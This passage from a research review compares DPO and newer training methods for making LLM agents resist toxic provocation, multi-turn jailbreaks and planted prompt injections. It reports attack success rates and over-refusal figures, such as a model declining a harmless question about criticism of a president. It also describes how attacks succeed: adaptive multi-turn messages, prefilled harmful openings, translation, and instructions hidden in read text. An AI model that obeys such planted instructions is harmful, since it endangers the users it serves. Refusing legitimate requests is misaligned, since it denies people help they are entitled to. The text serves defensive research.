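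This explanation is reasonable, and DPO's effect had to shrink somewhat. DPO alone lowered the gap by 0.070, but the two state controls together left a gap of only 0.011, so DPO could not have lowered it by another 0.070.

However, the factor will stay near one half only if DPO works as well on the text that gets past the controls as it does on ordinary insults. That text consists of hostile messages scoring below 0.5 and rewrites that kept some hostility. The training pairs used contexts from uncleaned threads, so there is no particular reason to expect DPO to work equally well on the text that remains after cleaning.

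With both controls in place, the standard errors also give DPO's factor a rough 95% range of 0.16 to 1.9, so DPO could have removed most of the remaining gap or nearly doubled it. The reduction of 0.0049 is also tiny, equivalent to about three fewer replies scoring close to 1 out of 600 downstream replies.

DPO looks somewhat better on the toxicity of the last reply, which fell from 0.020 to 0.011, or about 2.1 standard errors, when DPO was added to both controls. This is the best evidence in the comparison that DPO still helps in a cleaned thread, but with several measures, one could show a difference this large by chance.

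There is no such evidence for SPG. DPO lowered it in three settings and raised it slightly in the fourth, but every change was smaller than its error. Even without a defence, SPG was only 0.0149, less than two standard errors above zero, so there was little hidden influence for any defence to remove.

A paired analysis might settle some of this without new experiments. All nine conditions used 200 posts, and if the posts were the same, Wang and colleagues could compare each thread with and without DPO. This would cancel out differences between posts and probably make the errors smaller than those calculated here. The DPO results don't yet support their conclusion that each of the three defences is necessary.

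### Defences that share a classifier

People also often justify stacking several imperfect safeguards by multiplying their failure rates. Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this works when the failures are independent. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would then all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate is still 10%.

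The defences tested here are unlikely to fail independently, because Detoxify filtered the DPO pairs, flagged the messages and summaries to rewrite, and scored the replies. Their reductions in toxicity could therefore appear to multiply when measured with Detoxify, even if all the defences miss the same politely worded contempt.

DPO may still be less limited than the write gate in this respect, because it can generalise beyond its training pairs. A model that has learned not to match hostile text might also ignore contempt that Detoxify misses.

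### Why the worst replies got slightly worse

With DPO added to transcript control, the average gap halved but P95 rose from 0.175 to 0.203. The rise may be due to chance. With one run per post, each condition has 600 downstream replies, so P95 depends on roughly the 30 most toxic ones, and a few different replies could move it by this much.

It could also come from an interaction between DPO and the write gate. In a hypothetical example, a reply scores 0.9 before DPO, so the gate rewrites it and stores a version that scores 0.02. After DPO, the model writes a milder reply that scores 0.4, which the gate stores unchanged. The stored thread is then more toxic than it was before DPO, even though the model's own reply is less toxic.

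Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, describe a related problem with safety filters. Training a model to avoid a filter can push its replies towards the cut-off, where the filter makes the most mistakes. Their alternative rewards a model both for useful replies and for the distance between a reply's safety score and the cut-off:

R = u + |t − 0.5|

Here *u* is the score from a model that judges usefulness, and *t* is the filter's estimate that the reply is unsafe. A clearly unsafe reply scores almost as high for distance as a clearly safe one, because the filter can easily block it. In tests on four models, this training made what users saw less harmful without making any of the models significantly less helpful.

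Ball and Haupt's result doesn't directly explain the rise in P95, because they used reinforcement learning and tested harmful requests. A P95 of 0.203 is also well below the cut-off. The example above works only if Wang and colleagues scored replies after the gate had rewritten them, which their paper doesn't make clear. A developer who combines DPO with a gate can check for the problem by scoring both the model's original replies and the stored versions.

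### An output filter with two descriptions

A simple output filter had about the same average gap as DPO (0.0608 against 0.0605) and did better on the last reply and on P95. The filter needs no preference pairs or training, so these results would make DPO hard to justify as a sole defence, but the paper describes the filter in two incompatible ways.

According to the list of conditions, the filter replaces every message scoring above 0.5 with a placeholder before it enters the transcript or the summary. This is almost the same as the redacting write gate, which reduced gpt-4o-mini's average gap from 0.168 to 0.003. On Llama, however, the filter supposedly left a gap of 0.061, about twice the gap left by transcript control. A difference between the two models might explain some of this discrepancy, but probably not all of it.

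According to the discussion of the results, the filter acts only on the final reply. This explanation fits the low score for the last reply and the high P95, but not the average gap. If the earlier replies had matched those in the undefended runs, the average gap would have been about 0.097.

The comparison therefore cannot show what happens when an output filter removes toxic messages before anyone else reads them. Its P95 of 0.651 means some of the scored replies were unfiltered, because a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would have removed anything that toxic. Developers who already use a filter should check whether it changes the stored text or only what users see.

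### What developers can do with these results

Developers who control what the agent stores should probably start with the write gate, because it had the largest effect of any single control on both models and doesn't require access to the parameters. DPO is more useful when the agent has to read hostile text as written. For example, a moderation agent cannot judge an insult that the system has already rewritten, and an agent posting on somebody else's forum may have no control over the stored thread.

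DPO is also a sensible backup if the cleaning is unreliable. The evidence that it helps is fairly good alongside memory control and suggestive alongside transcript control. A developer with a working write gate and clean summaries should expect a small benefit at most, and weigh it against the side effects of training described earlier.

None of the nine conditions has a published usefulness score. Wang and colleagues say that a defence should preserve coherence, relevance and the quality of the replies, but they report only toxicity. An agent can't answer a useful argument if redaction has replaced it with a placeholder. This could easily happen, since Detoxify gives a high score to a harmless complaint about a "stupid essay". Rewriting should preserve more of the argument than redaction, although the rewriting model might change its meaning.

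Many developers cannot train the model. According to OpenAI's guide to DPO, the company is closing its fine-tuning service, which no longer accepts new users. Eligible existing customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, and each trained model will work only until OpenAI retires the model it is based on. The service also trains on single-turn conversations, so a developer would have to put an entire hostile thread into one prompt.

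The gpt-4o-mini results are encouraging for these developers because rewriting messages before storing them reduced the average gap by 96% with no training. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that cleaning text before storage can work well, although it studied a different problem. When several people shared a GPT-4o agent, one person's harmless preference, such as taking "last year" to mean the past 12 months, could enter the agent's memory and lead it to give someone else a wrong answer.

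Their defence used a language model to rewrite each record without such preferences before storing it. If the model could not separate a preference from the useful content, nothing was stored. In a simulated workplace chat, the share of later tasks affected by an earlier user's preference fell from 57% to 6%. That test used only nine preferences, and none involved hostility.

The same defence was much less effective for agents that stored code for querying hospital records. Contamination fell from 60% to 41% on one database and from 71% to 33% on another. The rewriter had cleaned the written description of each preference but left the code that carried it out, and the agent copied that code into later answers. A defence for agents that store plans, code or tool results would need to check those as well as the conversations.

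This rewriter also processed every record, not just those flagged by a classifier. For hostile threads, that could catch the mild-looking summaries that a cut-off of 0.5 misses, but it would require an extra model call for every message. A developer who cannot use DPO could try rewriting every message in a sample of threads and compare the later replies with those from a gate that rewrites only flagged messages.

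## Does the training hold against people who try to defeat it?

Plain DPO holds up badly against attackers who spread a harmful goal over several messages, at least when its training pairs contain only single requests. Pairs taken from whole conversations help more, and several newer methods do better than DPO, but none of them stops every attack. Almost all of this evidence comes from testing whether a model will give dangerous help, and few adversarial tests check whether someone can provoke it into abusive language.

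The hostile agent in the experiments by Wang and colleagues was a weak adversary. It followed a fixed script, and in the main comparison it wrote a single message before anyone had replied, so it couldn't try a different insult when one failed. A person who wants to embarrass a forum's agent can keep trying until the thread closes.

The tests of adversarial DPO came a little closer, but they only replayed messages that crowd workers had written to provoke a different chatbot.

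Results on harmful compliance are still useful here because the problem is similar. DPO leaves the model able to produce toxic language, so an attacker only has to find a context in which the training no longer suppresses it.

### The same loss can hide very different risks

In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a good training loss cannot by itself guarantee safety over a conversation. They measure risk as the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation of T turns.

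The DPO loss depends only on how likely the model is to give certain replies to the training prompts. Suppose an attacker's first message is longer than any of those prompts. Every context from then on includes that message, so none of them appears in the training data. Two models with exactly the same loss could therefore behave very differently in these contexts, with one giving no unsafe replies over ten turns and the other giving ten. Real models generalise from their training, so neither extreme is likely, but the loss does not rule them out. The same proof applies to the training method that Li and colleagues propose.

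Small risks also add up over a conversation, as in the earlier example of a 50-reply thread. If a model that has not yet failed has at least a chance *p* of failing on each turn, the chance of at least one failure in T turns is at least 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. With a 5% chance per turn, that is about 40% over ten turns.

A large DPO margin can also hide a weakness later in the reply. Suppose a harmful reply starts with a word that has a probability of 0.5, and training lowers this to 0.01 but changes nothing after that word. The whole reply is now 50 times less likely, which adds about 3.9 to the margin. But if an attacker gets the model past the first word, the rest of the reply is as likely as it was before training.

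### When training on single requests carries over

Li and colleagues also work out when training on single requests would reduce risk in a conversation. Their bound is

expected unsafe replies ≤ [1 − ρ × (1 − exp(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

The risk budget, B, is calculated from an attacker's conversations with the trained model. At each point in the trained model's replies, the original model would have some probability of writing an unsafe token, and B is the expected total of these probabilities. The table explains the other quantities, with invented example values.

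| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, ρ | Share of the budget at points that match a training example with the same harmful intent | 0.6 |
| Suppression, Δ | How far training lowered the unsafe probability in the matching example, on a log scale | 3 |
| Transfer slack, ε | How much the unsafe probability can differ between the conversation and its matching example, on a log scale | 0.5 |
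| Leakage, L | Unsafe probability that training added at points without such a match | Unknown |

A suppression of 3 means that training made unsafe tokens about 20 times less likely in the matching examples. The slack applies once to the original model and once to the trained one, so it could reduce that factor to about 7.4. The covered 60% of the budget would then shrink to about 8% of the original budget, while the other 40% would stay the same, giving a total of about 48% plus leakage.

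If the slack were 1.5, it would cancel the factor of 20, leaving no guaranteed gain. More suppression could restore some of that gain, but even perfect suppression would leave the uncovered 40%.

Li and colleagues warn that the budget can differ from the original model's own risk, because it uses the conversations that attackers have with the trained model, and the same attackers might have had different conversations with the original. Halving the budget therefore doesn't prove that training has halved the risk. They also don't estimate coverage, slack or leakage for any real model, so the bound shows how training could carry over but not that it did.

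The formula is a reason to train on many kinds of provocation when preparing an agent for hostile threads. Wang and colleagues trained on hostile contexts, which should improve coverage of similar insults. But someone who uses sarcasm or turns the agent's own words against it might still create a context that the training pairs do not cover.

### Training the refusal separately

In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) attribute part of DPO's weak generalisation to its gradient, which shrinks as the margin between the refusal and the harmful reply grows. DPO may therefore stop making the refusal more likely once the margin is large enough, even if the refusal's probability is still low. Training may also shift probability from the refusal to replies outside the training pairs, an effect called likelihood displacement.

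The measurements fit this account. Once a reply had begun harmfully, the DPO model was even less likely than the original model to switch to a refusal. DPO's changes were also concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply.

Their alternative, DOOR, gives each job its own term:

L = −log P(y⁺ | x, start of y⁻) − (2/β) × log σ( −β × log[P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x)] )

The first term trains the model to write the refusal, y⁺, even after the opening words of the harmful reply, y⁻. This term's weight does not shrink as the margin grows. The second term makes the harmful reply less likely than it was under the reference model.

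A second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the words that matter most in a refusal. It finds them by comparing the reference model to a safety-trained model, such as one trained with DPO. If "cannot" is 32 times as likely under the safety-trained model as under the reference model, the word's weight doubles.

The table shows attack success rates in conversations of several turns and in tests where the harmful reply had already begun.

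| Training | Several turns, Llama-3-8B | Reply already begun, Llama-3-8B | Several turns, Gemma-2-2B | Reply already begun, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 54.7% | 55.4% | 34.6% |
| DPO | 52.1% | 21.0% | 44.6% | 6.0% |
| DOOR | 48.9% | 5.5% | 52.5% | 0.9% |
| W-DOOR | 44.7% | 3.4% | 34.7% | 0.5% |

Both new methods did much better than DPO when the reply had already begun. This is partly because they use examples with harmful openings, which also made DPO more robust when added to its training.

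The gains were smaller in conversations. On Llama, DPO made no difference and W-DOOR removed only about a seventh of the successful attacks. On Gemma, DPO did better than DOOR. Zhao and colleagues suggest that none of the methods did well here because none used conversations in training.

An outside test of W-DOOR was also less favourable. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tried it on Gemma-2-2B against ten kinds of reworded harmful request. W-DOOR lowered average attack success only from 41.6% to 35.4%, and raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 2% to 9%.

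Their own method finds the neurons that refusals depend on most and switches them off in stages during DPO training, so that the rest of the model has to learn to refuse. After training, it switches them back on. Attack success on the same ten tests fell to 13.2%, and the model refused 4% of harmless requests. The 4% figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the training data included other prompts from the same over-refusal test. The result still suggests that changing where in the model DPO acts can make its effect more robust, without changing the loss.

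### Separate weights for reasoning and answers

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) argue that models often refuse because a request looks dangerous, without working out why it is. In two chat models, they switched off the attention components that seemed most important for reasoning. A probe could then barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but another probe still separated safe from unsafe text almost perfectly. This only modestly supports their argument, because the safety task was much easier from the start and a probe cannot show what the model uses to decide.

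One remedy starts with supervised fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning before the answer. In about 15% of the failures that remained, the reasoning was sound but the answer was harmful, or the reverse. Ordinary DPO treats the reasoning and answer as one reply, so it can fail to distinguish which part went wrong.

Alignment-Weighted DPO calculates a separate loss for each part:

L = w₁ × L(reasoning) + w₂ × L(answer)

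A judge model scores how harmful the reasoning and the answer are in both the preferred and rejected replies. The part whose scores differ more between the two replies gets more weight. If the scores differ by 1 for the reasoning and 3 for the answer, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75.

The table gives average attack success over 20 ways of rewording harmful requests, including translation and persuasion.

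| Model | Safety fine-tuning | The same, then DPO | Fine-tuning with reasoning | The same, then weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0% | 9.1% | 7.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3% | 1.0% | 7.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2% | 3.8% | 6.6% | 0.9% |

The two DPO columns start from different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting. Hu and colleagues also compared the two losses on the same preference data with Llama-3.1-8B, and the weighted version did better on both safety and general ability. Plain DPO had already reduced attack success to 1%, so there was little room for improvement.

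The weighted method's clearest advantage was on translated requests. After plain DPO, these attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 13.4% on Mistral, compared with 4.1% and 1.7% after the weighted version. The mGPT experiments suggest that DPO's reductions in toxicity carry over quite well between languages, but refusals evidently carry over less reliably. All these attacks used a single prompt, so they don't show how either method would perform in a long conversation.

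### TRACE against seven multi-turn attacks

TRACE, the method Li and colleagues built around their theory, also trains only on single requests. It changes which words in each reply get the most attention.

For refusals, it compares the original model with a copy whose ability to refuse has been largely removed. If the original finds a word much more likely than the copy does, that word is important to the refusal. Each word also gets credit for the words after it:

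Gⱼ = rⱼ + λ × Gⱼ₊₁

Here rⱼ is the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for word *j*, and λ is 0.5. Suppose that in "I cannot help", "I" scores 0.6, "cannot" scores 1 and "help" scores 0. The total for "I" is 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1, while the total for "cannot" is 1. "I" gets more weight because it leads into the refusal.

For harmful replies, TRACE picks up to ten positions where the model gives the harmful wording the highest probability relative to the reference model. It then targets both the word at each position and its most likely replacements. It also adds a penalty meant to limit damage to the model's other abilities.

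Every method used the same 400 harmful requests for training, each paired with a refusal and a rejected reply. An attack counted as successful if the judge found at least one reply in the conversation harmful. The table averages the results over seven attacks.

| Model | Before training | DPO | W-DOOR | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3% | 59.0% | 53.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 58.9% | 59.3% | 27.1% |
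| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4% | 55.0% | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | Unclear | 55.6% | 42.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.1% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 34.4% |

DPO barely helped the first three models and made Qwen-3.6-27B easier to attack. TRACE had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations of model and attack, averaging 28.98% overall. Li and colleagues give 52.81% for previous methods, but this is the average for W-DOOR alone. DPO's average was about 57.4%, and B-DPO's was almost the same. Li and colleagues did not test SafeDPO or Suan.

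Some of the comparison figures look like copying errors. All seven figures for Qwen-3.5-27B before training are identical to Llama's, so the table leaves that entry out. Six of W-DOOR's seven figures for Qwen-3.6-27B also match its figures for Llama to two decimal places. The DPO and TRACE results show no such pattern, so TRACE's lead over DPO is more trustworthy than its lead over W-DOOR.

The test may also understate what DPO can do, because it used only 400 pairs, while the PKU-SafeRLHF experiments described earlier used about 27,000 examples. But the loss clearly matters too, since adding only TRACE's word weights for refusals to DPO lowered Llama's average from 58.9% to 41.3%, with almost no extra training time.

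Two of the seven attacks replayed fixed messages, while the other five adapted to the model's replies. Averaged over all five models, the fixed attacks succeeded about 17% of the time against TRACE and the adaptive ones about 34%. Against DPO, they succeeded about 50% and 60% of the time. The attacks also differed in their requests and length, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is a reason to expect a determined person to succeed more often against a detoxified agent than the fixed attacks did.

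TRACE was weakest against the longest attack, which typically took about 70 turns and succeeded 54% of the time on average. The adaptive attacks all used an open model from 2024 to write their messages, and a current model might be a much stronger attacker.

### Safer models that refuse more

Llama refused 5.5% of harmless XSTest requests before training, 10.2% after DPO and 17.2% after TRACE. A gentler TRACE setting reduced these refusals to 12.2% and raised average attack success only from 27.1% to 31.3%. Many developers would probably prefer the gentler setting.

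At the strongest setting, Llama refused 47.5% of the harmless requests. Both 27-billion-parameter models used this setting, but Li and colleagues measured over-refusal only on Llama. The larger models may have over-refused less, because their training ran for fewer steps and changed only LoRA's added parameters. But their low attack success rates could still be partly due to over-refusal.

In one of the paper's examples, which resembles what might happen on a politics forum, the hidden goal was to get the model to explain why the president is stupid. After a general discussion of political leaders, the user asked what people most often criticise the current president for. The model declined to answer, describing criticism of political leaders as illegal or harmful. The judge recorded a successful defence, although an agent that did this in a real thread would be civil but of little use.

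### Training on whole conversations

Developers can also include attacks in the training data. *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called MUSE-D, which uses an ordinary DPO loss. The preference pairs come from simulated attack conversations. Some are from the turn where the model gave a harmful answer, and others are from earlier turns that often led to one. The model rewrites its own reply to make it safer, and the rewrite becomes the preferred reply.

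The preferred and rejected replies both answer the same message in the same conversation. This avoids a weakness of the matched-thread pairs used by Wang and colleagues, in which the preferred reply answered a different message from the rejected one. The same approach could work for insults, with the model rewriting its own hostile replies.

The table averages attack success over three multi-turn attacks.

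| Model | Before training | DPO | MUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.3% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 22.8% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 37.7% | 26.2% |

Plain DPO accounted for most of the improvement on all three models. MUSE-D's extra benefit was largest on Qwen, where about 70% of it came from one attack, whose success rate fell from 38.5% to 14.5%. Llama-3-8B scored 6.71 out of 10 for conversation quality after MUSE-D, compared with 6.96 after DPO and 7.14 before training.

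In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check by retraining both methods on the same set of attack conversations. Safety training mainly affects the opening words of a reply, so their own method makes the model write a short assessment of what the user wants, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, before replying.

ShallowDefend uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO. In one version, a simple rule rewards the model for making the right decision on the final turn, which is possible because the researchers know in advance which conversations are harmful. In the other, a judge model scores the reply. Half of the training conversations are harmless, to discourage the model from refusing everything.

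The table shows the average share of attacks that each model handled safely across five test sets, and the share of harmless XSTest requests it refused.

| Training | Safe, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless refused, Llama-3.1-8B | Safe, Qwen3-8B | Harmless refused, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 10.0% | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| DPO | 69.4% | 10.4% | 80.2% | 26.0% |
| MUSE-D | 67.2% | 8.4% | 85.7% | 20.4% |
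| ShallowDefend, rule | 90.4% | 20.4% | 93.4% | 26.4% |
| ShallowDefend, judge | 92.9% | 21.6% | 87.6% | 16.8% |

MUSE-D did slightly worse than DPO on Llama but better on Qwen, so its advantage is less consistent than Yan and colleagues found. Training on conversations seems to help plain DPO. Its safe share on Llama rose by nearly ten points here, whereas the same model hardly improved in the TRACE comparison, where the training data contained only single requests. The two studies used different attacks and judges, so this is weak evidence at best.

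ShallowDefend was safer than DPO on both models, but its Llama versions refused about twice as many harmless requests. On Qwen, the judge version was safer and less likely to refuse them. Instructing the original Qwen model to assess, decide and then reply achieved much of the gain without training, raising its share of safe replies to about 71%. A developer who cannot train a model could try the same instruction, although it helped Llama much less.

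The averages are worse when people write the attacks. On a set of human-written conversations that none of the methods had trained on, Llama trained with DPO handled 46.7% safely and Qwen handled 53.6%. The best ShallowDefend versions reached 71.1% and 75.2%, so about 29% and 25% of these attacks still succeeded.

### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

An attacker may not need to talk to the agent. Agents read web pages, documents and other people's posts, and an attacker could plant an instruction in any of these, such as one to insult the next person who asks a question. A model that has learned to stay calm when insulted has not necessarily learned to ignore such an instruction.

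In *SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train models to ignore instructions inserted into the text they process. They took ordinary tasks and inserted an instruction from a different task into that text. The preferred reply carried out the original task, and the rejected reply obeyed the inserted instruction. Both replies already existed in the source dataset, so nobody had to label anything.

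Simple planted instructions never succeeded against any of the five models trained this way. Stronger attacks, which used a computer search to find effective wording, succeeded against Mistral-7B-Instruct 89% of the time before the training and 1% after it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate fell from 97% to 8%. Neither model became less useful on a general test. Supervised training on the preferred replies alone left the rates at 27% for Mistral and 45% for Llama, so including the rejected replies clearly helped here.

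These results come from one narrow test, which counted an attack as successful if the reply began with a particular word. Researchers later got past the defence with attacks designed for it. Razin and colleagues also found that further preference training on only about 370 prompts can weaken a model's refusals.
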